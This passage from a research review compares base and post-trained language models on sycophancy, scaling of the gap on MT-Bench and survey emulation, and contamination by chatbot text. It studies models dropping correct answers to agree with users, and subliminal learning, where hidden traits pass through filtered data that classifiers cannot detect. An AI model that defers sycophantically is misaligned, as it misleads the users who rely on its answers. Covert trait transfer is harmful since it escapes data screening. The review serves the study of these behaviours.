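When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the tuned models switched to the named option on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most switched almost as readily on firmly held answers as on loosely held ones. The exception was Qwen2.5 Instruct, which switched less often than its base model on its firmest answers.

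Base models also switched answers when an objection proposed a different one. Llama-3.1's base model switched on about half of the questions, however firmly it had held its answer, while Mistral's never switched on the answers it held most firmly. The evidence that post-training introduces a new behavior is therefore much stronger for bare objections than for these.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives some support for treating these as different behaviors. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the ten attention heads that mattered most for an opinion stated before the answer were also among the most important when the user objected and named an alternative. Only four of the ten were among the most important when the user objected without naming one. Several of the heads involved in responding to this bare objection encode the model's original answer, apparently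 to suppress it. This part of the study covered only tuned models, so it can't show whether those heads already worked this way in the base model.

### What exemplars would test

Yao and colleagues gave their base models no exemplars. In the conversations, each base model received only its tuned counterpart's chat template and its own earlier answer. The base OLMo-2 model stopped answering with a letter after the user's reply, so the researchers left it out.

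Even a slight change in the role the prompt gives the model can affect the results. When the OLMo-2 base model was given single questions with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, the professor still had more influence than an anonymous suggestion, but the user no longer had more influence than the professor. A full assistant prompt might change the results further.

Exemplars could also help explain why the base models kept their answers. The models may have discounted the objection as worthless, or they may simply have repeated the letter already in the text. A suitable prompt would contain four short conversations on other topics, all with the same objection from the user. In two of them the assistant keeps a correct answer, and in the other two it corrects a wrong one. Both reactions would then appear equally often, so copying the more common one couldn't produce the result.

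If the base model then gave up correct answers as often as the tuned one, pretraining plus a short prompt would be enough to produce the behavior. If it kept them, there would be considerably stronger evidence that post-training adds something. The tuned model should get the same four conversations, because they might make it more resistant. A prompt in which the assistant always gave in would be much less informative, for the same reason that a refusal exemplar complicates tests of refusal.

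Another version of the prompt could contain only ordinary two-turn conversations with no objections. Comparing the two versions would show whether the assistant role is enough to make the base model defer to the user, or whether the prompt must also include examples of an assistant responding to doubt.

### Matching the wording of the opinion

A base model may interpret a sentence differently than a tuned model does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* mainly used "I believe the answer is (B)", but avoided this wording in its comparison with the base Llama-3.1-8B. It argues that a base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are, because post-training establishes that convention.

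Both models instead received the statement "The answer is (B)." before an answer that began "The answer is (". The tuned model kept its chat template. With this matched wording, the two models shared seven of their ten most influential early heads, which carry the stated answer, and nine of their ten most influential later heads, which retrieve the model's final answer. Post-training had more than doubled the average effect of the early heads, as an earlier section described, but the average effect of the later heads barely changed (0.117 before and 0.118 after).

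Removing the pronouns makes the comparison fairer but changes what it measures. The statement is no longer attributed to a user, so the shared heads show that both models adopt an asserted answer, not that the base model defers to a person. The base model might also have been continuing a sentence it had just read. The study's evidence against simple copying comes from the tuned model.

### Base models that almost never follow a cue

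Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a very different conclusion about single questions. They tested seven misleading cues, among them a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, wrongly labeled exemplars and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. A question counted as flipped if the model got it right without the cue and then chose the cue's wrong option. It counted as resisted if the model was right both times. The totals were:

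| Model family | Base, flipped | Base, resisted | Tuned, flipped | Tuned, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 3,162 | 5,953 | 6,733 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3,925 | 5,222 | 11,236 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95 | 1,342 | 5,626 | 5,664 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7,146 | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 3,677 | 11,906 |

Four of the five base models almost never followed a cue. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates the tendency to follow cues. They treat Qwen2.5 as an exception and suggest that text from tuned models in its pretraining data may be responsible.

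Gap and push can't explain why the results of Gupta and colleagues conflict with those of Yao and colleagues. Base models have smaller gaps, so an equal push should change their answers more often than it changes those of tuned models. Yao and colleagues observed this, but Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in four out of five families.

The format is a more likely cause. Each base model received the same input as its tuned counterpart, but far fewer of the base models' questions met the conditions for either count. For Llama-3.1, the base model had about 3,200 such questions and the tuned model about 12,700. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because in Yao and colleagues' test the base model answered 64% of MMLU questions correctly and the tuned one 67%. The prompts in that test ended with "Answer:", so a letter was the natural continuation for a base model.

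The results on one small dataset are especially suspicious, because the base models of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all resisted the cue on exactly 81 questions and flipped on none. This would happen if all four chose the same letter every time, since each would be right whenever that letter was correct and no cue would change its answer. If the base models did this more widely, their flip rates were low because they weren't doing the task, not because they resisted the cues.

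Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a base model's internal activity could separate the questions on which its tuned counterpart flipped from those on which it resisted. They measured this with AUROC, the probability of ranking a random flipped question above a random resisted one, so 0.5 is chance. For a user's suggested answer, the average score in the four base models other than Qwen was 0.70 with the suggestion in the prompt and 0.54 without it. For five of the other cues, including the cue in the prompt raised the score by only 0.03 on average. The base models' activity therefore reflected an explicit suggestion but showed little trace of the subtler cues. This result agrees fairly well with that of Yao and colleagues on the one cue that both studies tested.

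### Base models that give way under pressure

Other studies contradict the finding that base models mostly withstand objections. In Yang and colleagues' study, base models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than the released models did. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half of their answers after a bare challenge.

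Yang and colleagues' rebuttals were much more forceful than "Are you sure?" Another model invented a plausible wrong answer and false support for it, which at its strongest included a made-up citation. In half of the trials, the rebuttal came before the question, so the prompt contained no earlier answer from the model. In those trials, the rebuttal was more like a suggestion in the prompt than an objection in conversation.

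The prompt for the base models also ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change, while the tuned models got an ordinary chat turn. The test also didn't include a neutral reply to show how often a base model would abandon a correct answer anyway. These problems make the base models' high rates a poor measure of what post-training removed.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral stories that the model had to call "wrong" or "acceptable". They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint had the same starting point, and they ran each story with both verdicts. The user then disagreed, expressed doubt or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels marked the speakers.

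The neutral remark was essential because Olmo-3-7B, at the end of its first stage of pretraining, dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a remark that applied no pressure. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted this rate from the rate after an opposing opinion. By this measure, the finished base model still gave way 54 percentage points more often under pressure. Most of this effect appeared late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions and the figure rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps.

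Most lineages already deferred to the user before post-training, which raised or lowered the rate of deference by a median of 11 points. One exception was Apertus v1 8B, whose rate rose from 10 to 27 points with supervised fine-tuning.

The number of options may explain part of the conflict with Yao and colleagues. When there are only two, telling the model that "wrong" is mistaken implies that the answer should be "acceptable". A bare objection then implicitly names an alternative, and some of Yao and colleagues' base models also changed their answers when an alternative was named. Yao and colleagues report an exception to their result for bare objections on the dataset with two options per question. A model may also change a planted moral verdict more readily than a correct factual answer that it chose itself.

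### Which stage of post-training is responsible

Studies that agree post-training plays a role still disagree about the effects of its stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization (2026)* found that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Yang and colleagues found that the same stage raised the model's agreement on opinions by only 2.2 points and its rate of yielding to rebuttals by 3.3. A low rate can double by gaining a few points, so these results may be compatible.

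On Yang and colleagues' opinion test, supervised fine-tuning raised the same model's score by 8.0 points, and the final stage of reinforcement learning raised it by 11.7 points, the largest increase of any stage. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases formed by their three models and three sycophancy tests.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy (2026)* offers a reason why the direction varies. Preference training raises agreement if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highly rewarded answers that the starting model can produce, and can lower it if they are underrepresented. In the paper's experiments, this imbalance predicted the direction in which the models changed. Preference training can therefore amplify an existing tendency, and the effect depends on the starting model and the preference data.

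### Similar rates on different questions

A base model and its tuned version may yield to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would make a released model yield. They first used an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error disappeared when they added that checkpoint's response to pressure.

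For the released Tülu-3-8B, its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while an assistant that other developers trained from the same base model removed only 19%. For six released models compared this way, the base model removed at most 15%.

Two assistants from the same base responded very differently to disagreement about one story, in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the planted verdict, the probability that Hermes-3 would change the verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, the probability rose from 49% to 60%.

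For five versions of Olmo-3-7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training seem to affect how often a model defers to the user far less than they affect which questions it defers on.

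## How the gap changes with model size

A larger base model has learned more in pretraining and tends to make better use of a prompt, so it might need less post-training to act as an assistant. That idea combines three claims. The weakest is that prompted base models score higher as they get larger, which can be true even if tuned models improve just as fast. A stronger claim is that their gap with tuned models narrows with size, and the strongest is that it eventually closes.

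### Gaps on MT-Bench

The nine pairs that Zhao and colleagues compared include a small and a large model from each of two Llama generations. For these models and GPT-4, the table shows the tuned model's lead in MT-Bench points, both as a number and as a percentage of the points the prompted base model missed. For example, Llama-3-8B scored 6.84 out of 10 with the prompt, missing 3.16 points. Its tuned version scored 1.45 points higher, which is 46% of the missing points.

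| Base model | Lead, opening question | Lead, follow-up | Share of missing points, opening | Share of missing points, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.39 | 2.00 | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.24 | 0.42 | −10% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.45 | 2.77 | 46% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.25 | 3.42 | 55% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 3.99 | 49% | 80% |

The prompted base models' scores rose with size in both Llama generations, on opening questions and follow-ups alike. In Llama-2, the gap closed on the opening questions and narrowed on the follow-ups. In Llama-3, it narrowed by 0.20 points on the opening questions but widened by 0.65 on the follow-ups, for which URIAL's single-turn exemplars are a poor guide.

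A change of 0.20 in the gap is too small to mean much. If all four Llama-3 scores vary between runs as much as the tuned Mistral's did, rerunning alone would give that change a standard deviation of 0.16.

The gap shrinks much more than that in Llama-2, and closes, but in large part because the tuned models improved so little. From 7B to 70B, the prompted score on opening questions rose by 1.86 points and the tuned score by only 0.23. The tuned 70B model still had plenty of room to improve, since it scored 7.37 and the much smaller tuned Llama-3-8B scored 8.29. In Huang and colleagues' separate runs on Llama-2, the gap also narrowed but did not close. From 13B to 70B, it fell from 2.00 points to about 0.3 on opening questions and from 2.27 to 1.64 on follow-ups.

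### What changes along with size

Post-training recipes differ between the families. The opening-question gaps of the two 70B models differ by about 1.5 points, mostly because Llama-3's tuned version was much better. That difference is far larger than the effect of size within Llama-3, so a plot of all five gaps against size would mostly reflect how good each developer's post-training was at the time.

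The maximum score of 10 also affects the trend. Once a tuned model scores close to 10, as Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 did, any further rise in the prompted score tends to shrink the gap, whatever the true difference in quality. As a share of the points by which the prompted model fell short of 10, the Llama-3 gap on opening questions grew with model size from 46% to 55%. It isn't obvious which measure is better, but because the trend reverses with the choice of measure, it is weak evidence that the gap either shrinks or grows with size.

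Using the same prompt at every model size may be unfair. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the style of the exemplar answers affected small models much more than large ones, so a badly suited prompt would mainly lower the scores of small models and exaggerate the benefit of size. Adding one exemplar found by search raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.66 points, over three times the change in the gap between the two Llama-3 sizes. A better design would search for a prompt separately at each size, with equal effort.

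GPT-4 is especially hard to include in a trend by model size because OpenAI has not published its size and because GPT-4 also judged its own tuned version's answers. Mixtral-8x22B, whose gaps were 0.50 and 1.11, is hard to place because it uses only about a quarter of its parameters for each token.

### One family, one prompt

Askell and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving one fixed prompt to models with the same design and pretraining data. Contractors compared the prompted models in conversation, and the group converted these choices into Elo ratings. On this scale, which is also used in chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The rating rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion.

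Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the similar scores to the contractors, who had brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If they are right, a prompted model's score can stop rising because the graders no longer notice improvements.

The slope may also depend on sampling. When Bai and colleagues later had contractors rate the context-distilled versions, the ratings were closer together. They attributed this mainly to no longer using top-p sampling, though the contractors and their expectations had also changed.

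Prompting also reduced toxic text in response to toxic inputs more in larger models, and the reduction became much larger at about 12 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity rose steadily with size. These results support the claim that prompts work better on larger models, for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The comparison did not include a tuned assistant, so it can't show whether the gap between prompted and tuned models narrowed.

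Bai and colleagues trained assistants at a range of sizes in this family and tested them on standard measures of knowledge and language. When the tests included no examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. When the tests included examples, the two large tuned models did about as well as their base models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain from post-training increased with size.

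The gap in assistant behavior seems to have stayed wide in this family. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a later round of training that skipped context distillation and started reinforcement learning (RL) directly from the pretrained models. Distillation had brought little benefit, since "the improvement from RL was much more significant." This remark is about training procedure and doesn't measure the gap, but it would be surprising if prompting had nearly caught up.

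### Larger base models and wrong suggestions

Resistance to a user's false claim does not follow the MT-Bench pattern. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had two options, and some prompts included an endorsement of the wrong one from, for example, a hesitant user, an expert or someone offering a bribe. The base models got no exemplars.

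Each model's score was its worst-case flip rate, the highest rate that any manipulation produced. The tuned model had the lower rate in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Post-training was risky for models below 7 billion parameters because it typically raised the worst-case flip rate by 42 points when it hurt and lowered it by 9 when it helped.

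Flip rates fell with size among tuned models but showed no clear trend among base models. The gap was therefore mixed or even reversed among the smallest models and tended to widen with size. In base models, two changes worked against each other. From the smallest to the largest base model in a family, the correct answer's lead grew by a median of 2.88 units of log-odds, but the suggestion also moved the larger model 0.85 units further. In tuned models, the lead grew by 7.68 units and the suggestion moved the larger model 1.44 units less. The base–tuned comparisons cover only 87 distinct questions, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other material.

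Yao and colleagues extended their measurements of gap and push to Llama-3.1 at 70B and Qwen2.5 at 14B, 32B and 72B. Size did little to make a base model firmer. The typical lead of its answer stayed between 2 and 5 units from 7B to 72B, and post-training multiplied that lead at every size. In plain text, the 70B base Llama had a lead of 3.5 units, smaller than the tuned 8B model's 5.0, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. The push from a user's plain suggestion did not shrink with size.

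The base models' leads grew more in De Marez and colleagues' study, perhaps because it included many models below 7B. The two studies also chose different questions and measured the lead differently.

As base models got larger, a professor's opinion gained influence relative to a user's, a sensible change that occurred without post-training. The user's opinion had more influence in the smaller base models. Its advantage fell from 0.75 to 0.13 units between the two Llama sizes. In Qwen2.5 it went from 0.5 to −0.5, so the professor's opinion had more influence in the largest model. The tuned Qwen2.5 models changed in the same direction.

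Neither the smaller nor the larger base models clearly discounted an unreliable stranger. In the chat template, the tuned Qwen2.5 discounted the stranger by 0.2 units at 7B and by 3.6 to 4.3 units at the larger sizes, so the gap on this behavior widened considerably. However, the base models had no exemplars, and a prompt that showed an assistant dismissing a bad source might have narrowed the gap.

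### When the base model is ahead

On some tasks the tuned model does worse than the base model, and the gap has not narrowed with size. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce Americans' answers to 59 survey questions on economic issues. They used two methods. In emulation, the model answers as an individual participant 100 times, and the answers form a distribution. In estimation, the model directly states what percentage of people would choose each option.

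To emulate a survey participant, a base model continues an interview transcript. If the participant should represent a particular group, the transcript includes an earlier exchange in which the participant says something such as "I am a Democrat." The tuned model gets an instruction to simulate a participant. Another model then assigns each written answer to one of the survey's four options.

The errors below are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the predicted answers would have to move along the ordered options to match the real ones. They are averages over the general population and six groups. A prediction that gave every option equal weight would have an error of 0.582.

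| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3, 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3, 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base model's lead in emulation grew from 0.158 at the smaller Olmo size to 0.200 at the larger, and the tuned model's lead in estimation grew from 0.002 to 0.113. The 32B tuned model belongs to the later Olmo 3.1 release, so the recipe may have changed along with the size.

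The larger base model was no better at emulation than the 7B model, but it kept to the role more reliably. The judge could use 87% of its answers, compared with 79% for the 7B model. The tuned models' answers were far more alike than the base models', and raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 did not fix this. The tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

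Grief-Albert and colleagues also ran a longer series, Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B, using the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters instead of written answers. The base model was ahead at every size. Its error was lowest at 8B, but at 14B its error was almost as high as if it had given every option equal probability. The same 14B base model did much better when it answered in its own words, so the high error probably came from a stronger preference for certain letters. A researcher who had only the letter probabilities could have mistaken that preference for a loss of ability.

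In the game-prediction study, Shapira and colleagues found that the base model's advantage grew with size. Between models below 3 billion parameters and those with at least 14 billion, the median difference in correlation with people's decisions rose from 0.22 to 0.36 for bargaining, from 0.35 to 0.43 for negotiation, and from 0.04 to 0.11 for the repeated two-player games. These size groups pool pairs from many families, so the large and small models also differ in developer and recipe. Still, neither study gives any evidence that the gap on these tasks narrows as models grow.

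### The largest current models

Outside researchers can't run these comparisons on most of the largest current models because the developers have not released the base versions. Shapira et al. and Grief-Albert et al. both say this limits their conclusions. Zhao et al. could test GPT-4's base model only because OpenAI gave them access through a research program. They compared it with a tuned version from March 2023.

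Extrapolating from the trends in open models would be risky. In Bai and colleagues' model family, post-training lowered test scores in small models and raised them in larger ones, with the switch somewhere below 13 billion parameters. It reliably improved resistance to wrong suggestions only above about 7 billion. Results from the smaller models alone would have been misleading in both cases. The gap closed at Llama-2-70B but was wide again at the same size one generation later, so that result isn't a sound basis for prediction either.

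A good score from a closed model also doesn't show how large the gap is between that model and its prompted base model. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the survey distributions better than any open model in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, with an error of 0.267. Its base model might do nearly as well with a suitable prompt, or much worse, but only Anthropic can test this.

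## Text from tuned assistants inside the control

A prompted base model is supposed to show what a model can do without post-training, but post-training often affects the result indirectly, through text from tuned assistants. The exemplars in the prompt may come from ChatGPT or imitate it, and recent base models have trained on large amounts of text written by assistants. This usually makes a base model resemble its tuned counterpart more closely, so the comparison understates the effect of post-training.

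Text from tuned assistants in the prompt matters more for some questions than for others. If a prompt is enough to make the base Llama-2 model answer politely, then Llama-2 didn't need its own post-training to do so, regardless of who wrote the prompt. But if the prompt is modeled on ChatGPT, the result doesn't show whether anyone could have built a polite assistant from pretraining alone, because ChatGPT's developers used post-training to get the answers the prompt imitates.

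### Who wrote the exemplars

Lin and colleagues adapted URIAL's system prompt from the one for Llama-2's chat version. Post-training influenced the example answers even more. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists, presumably because training on human feedback rewarded them for it, and they gave the example answers the same layout.

The URIAL paper also added words to its prompt that post-training had made more likely in the paper's own comparison of base and tuned models. The refusal in the prompt contains "sorry", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", all of which the comparison had picked out, so the prompt supplies some of the words that base models had been found to use too rarely.

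Some of the longer prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested contain text written by tuned models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the SkillMix examples, such as a seven-part plan for teaching older people to use computers, and GPT-4o wrote the second turns in the two-turn exemplars. GPT-4 then graded the base models' answers on MT-Bench. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, imitating these closely related models would raise a base model's score without improving its answers.

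Authorship alone probably doesn't explain SkillMix's good results. Random SkillMix examples beat random Evol-Instruct examples, but Evol-Instruct did better when Zhao and colleagues searched each set for examples that suited Mistral-7B v0.2. Adding three of these from Evol-Instruct to URIAL gave a score of 7.68 on MT-Bench's opening questions and a 9.22% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, while adding three from SkillMix gave 7.43 and 8.55%. The choice of examples within a set seems to matter at least as much as the choice of set. The two sets also contain different questions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of authorship.

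### Continuing what the tuned model has written

Tuned text also enters the token-by-token comparison that Lin and colleagues used to argue that post-training changes little. A tuned model first answers a question *q*, always choosing its most probable token, which produces the tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. At each position *t*, the base model receives the question and everything the tuned model has written so far. Software then finds the rank of the tuned model's next token, *o*ₜ, among the base model's predictions:

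*P*(· | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁; θ)

A position is "unshifted" if *o*ₜ is the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it is the second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. For Llama-2-7B, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal.

Later studies found similar patterns. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method to a model fine-tuned on reasoning data and found that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choices even less. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is less certain.

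The base model never has to write an answer by itself. When it predicts the hundredth token, its input already contains 99 tokens written by a tuned assistant, which act as a prompt tailored to that question. Base models are good at continuing text in a similar way, so one would expect high agreement even if the base model would have written something very different by itself.

The average agreement rate can be misleading for refusals. Suppose a tuned model refuses a harmful request in 50 tokens, beginning with "Sorry". The base model would have begun with "Sure" and complied, but given "Sorry", it predicts each of the other 49 tokens. The agreement rate is 98%, although the two models would have done opposite things.

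A base model can match a high share of tokens and still write a different answer. If it matched each token with an independent probability of 77.7%, it would reproduce the first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰). Real matches are not independent, and many mismatches are harmless synonyms. But after the first mismatch, a base model writing its own answer would be continuing its own text, and the comparison does not cover that case.

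Lin and colleagues found that the models diverge most at the start of an answer, where the base model has seen the least tuned text. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of long answers the base model gave it a probability close to 1. They take this as evidence that post-training is superficial, but the objection also predicts it. A third explanation is that later words in any text are easier to predict. Running the same test on answers written by people would show how much of the trend is specific to tuned models.

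The comparison is better evidence about the base model's knowledge. In one answer, the base model's first choices included the word "Chihuahua" and facts about the dog's weight and length. If the preceding text had not already revealed those facts, the base model must have learned them in pretraining. Lin and colleagues write that a suitable beginning, such as "Thank you for asking! The", can bring out such knowledge.

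A fairer test would give the base model only the first few tokens of the tuned answer and let it write the rest. The experiments with "Okay" on Olmo-3-7B came close, because the base model had to solve each math problem itself after a fixed two-token opening. A prompted base model that writes its whole answer avoids the problem, unless its exemplars include text from a tuned assistant.

### Assistant text in the pretraining data

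A base model can also learn about assistants from its pretraining data. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of its answers online, and web crawls collect them. Developers also add instructions and answers on purpose, usually in the last part of pretraining, called mid-training or annealing.

*Olmo 3* (2025) lists the contents of such a mixture. The mid-training data contain 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1 billion come from the fine-tuning data for the Tülu 3 assistant and 5 billion from Flan, an older collection of instruction tasks. Another 8.3 billion tokens are reasoning data, including traces from the tuned models QwQ and Gemini. More than half of the mixture is labeled synthetic. The developers included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the base model for post-training.

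They also removed the Tülu data's chat markers and separated the messages with blank lines. The base model has therefore seen many user requests followed by assistant answers in plain text, which is also the format of most prompts for base models. The reasoning traces may help explain why "Okay" worked so well as an opening, since such traces often begin with it.

Other developers do much the same:

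- *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports moving a substantial part of its instruction data into a final pretraining stage of 300 billion tokens, which reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed later.
- *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one model whose annealing data were 20% instruction-style text. Another, MiniCPM, mixed fine-tuning data into this stage.
- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) says that annealing data typically contain more instruction-following text than earlier data. Its own models trained on some so that they would be familiar with the format of their tests.
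- *Safety Pretraining* turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a request and explains why. It often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations.

These practices make the line between pretraining and post-training partly arbitrary. If a developer moves a million instruction examples from fine-tuning to the end of pretraining, the final assistant may hardly change, but the base model will act more like an assistant and the measured effect of post-training will shrink.

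Mid-training can greatly change the behavior that a control is supposed to measure. In Huang and Cai's study, Olmo-3-7B's deference to the user more than doubled soon after its developers added data with instructions. Oh and colleagues found base models that could already write valid tool calls, and these models may have learned the format in a similar way.

Ordinary web text can have the same effect even if the developer didn't intend it. Suppose reinforcement learning makes an early chatbot flatter its users, and people post its conversations online. A later base model trained on those conversations may flatter users when prompted to act as a chatbot. Its own post-training would then add little flattery, and comparing the prompted base model with its post-trained version would correctly show a small gap. But that wouldn't mean flattery arises without post-training, because it came from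 the early chatbot's post-training.

Some of what a base model knows about the assistant role may come from sources other than chatbot text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and found a direction in their internal activity associated with acting as an assistant. Adding this direction to the base models as they completed self-descriptions mostly produced helpful human characters. The paper concludes that the association with being an AI came mainly from post-training. If chatbot transcripts were the main source of the role, the base models should have described themselves as chatbots more often. However, the paper tested only two pairs of models, and a direction taken from tuned models might miss part of what the base models had learned.

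*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that LLaMA 1 7B refused some harmful requests, although it was trained only on data from before ChatGPT. Chatbot transcripts in the training data may make recent base models refuse more often or more fluently, but base models can refuse some requests without them.

### Whether a style can bring values with it

A defender of URIAL could reply that its exemplars convey a style, not a set of values. The whole prompt is 671 words long and contains one refusal, which is too little to explain how to answer every kind of request, so most of what the model needs to behave well must come from pretraining.

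The prompt does contain little information, but selecting a character takes far less information than describing one. Suppose a base model initially puts the odds that a document is a chatbot transcript at 1 to 1,000, and each typical feature, such as a cheerful greeting or a numbered list of topics, is four times as likely in a transcript as in other text. If the features are independent, five of them make the odds about even, and ten raise them to roughly 1,000 to 1. The model can then use everything else it has learned about chatbots, including what they refuse, even though the exemplars show almost none of it.

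Text from tuned assistants in the prompt and in the pretraining data can therefore reinforce each other. If a model has seen chatbot text in pretraining, a prompt in ChatGPT's style could lead it to reproduce other habits that ChatGPT acquired in post-training. The style would have much less effect on a model that had never seen a chatbot.

Adding one sentence of explicit refusal to an exemplar raised Llama-2-7B's safety score in Huang and colleagues' tests, so a small change in wording can affect behavior that most people would consider a matter of values. But a short description of a polite assistant was enough to make Pythia 12B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, refuse harmful requests. A prompt can therefore produce refusals in a model that learned nothing about ChatGPT in training.

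These results are evidence against the claim that style and values are separate, but they don't show how much chatbot text contributes. To measure that, researchers could train two small base models on the same data, but remove assistant conversations from one model's set. They could then give both models the URIAL prompt. If only the model trained on assistant conversations refused the right requests, the prompt would be drawing on text from earlier chatbots. If both did equally well, the defender's reply would be much stronger.

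### Traits that readers can't see in the text

Text from a tuned model might also carry traits that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a certain animal, and had it write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the teacher's preference, while a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary model did not.

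*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 sets of numbers per teacher. After tuning on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control's, so screening exemplars for suspicious content would not have helped.

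However, the effect is not universal. Ministral-8B showed almost none of it, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models with a preference for those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended heavily on context. After training with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, Qwen mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only about 13% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

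Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in base models, and it survived when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M. LoRA is therefore not necessary, at least in a model that small. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model, which matters here because ChatGPT's style usually reaches base models from other developers. The table shows how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among those students:

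| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

By chance alone, more than about 4% of the students in the last row would rarely exceed every control, so traits do pass between model families, but much less often and much more weakly than between copies of the same model. The medians also exclude all the students that showed no clear effect.

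Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Training on these kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

The experiments in the table give little reason to suspect a hidden trait in URIAL's three exemplars. The students in those experiments all trained on thousands of sequences, which changed their weights, whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Three exemplars are also a very small sample for inferring frequencies. The experiments can't rule out an effect from a prompt, since they didn't test one, but the exemplars' visible style is a much more obvious concern.

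Pretraining data are a more plausible source of such an effect because the base model does train on them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that even ordinary answers can transfer a skill. A teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. However, the student already had some of this skill, and the teacher had been trained specifically for it. In a mixture like Olmo 3's, where the synthetic text comes from several other models, hidden transfer probably affects the base model less than the plain content of the text does.

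### Ways to reduce the contamination

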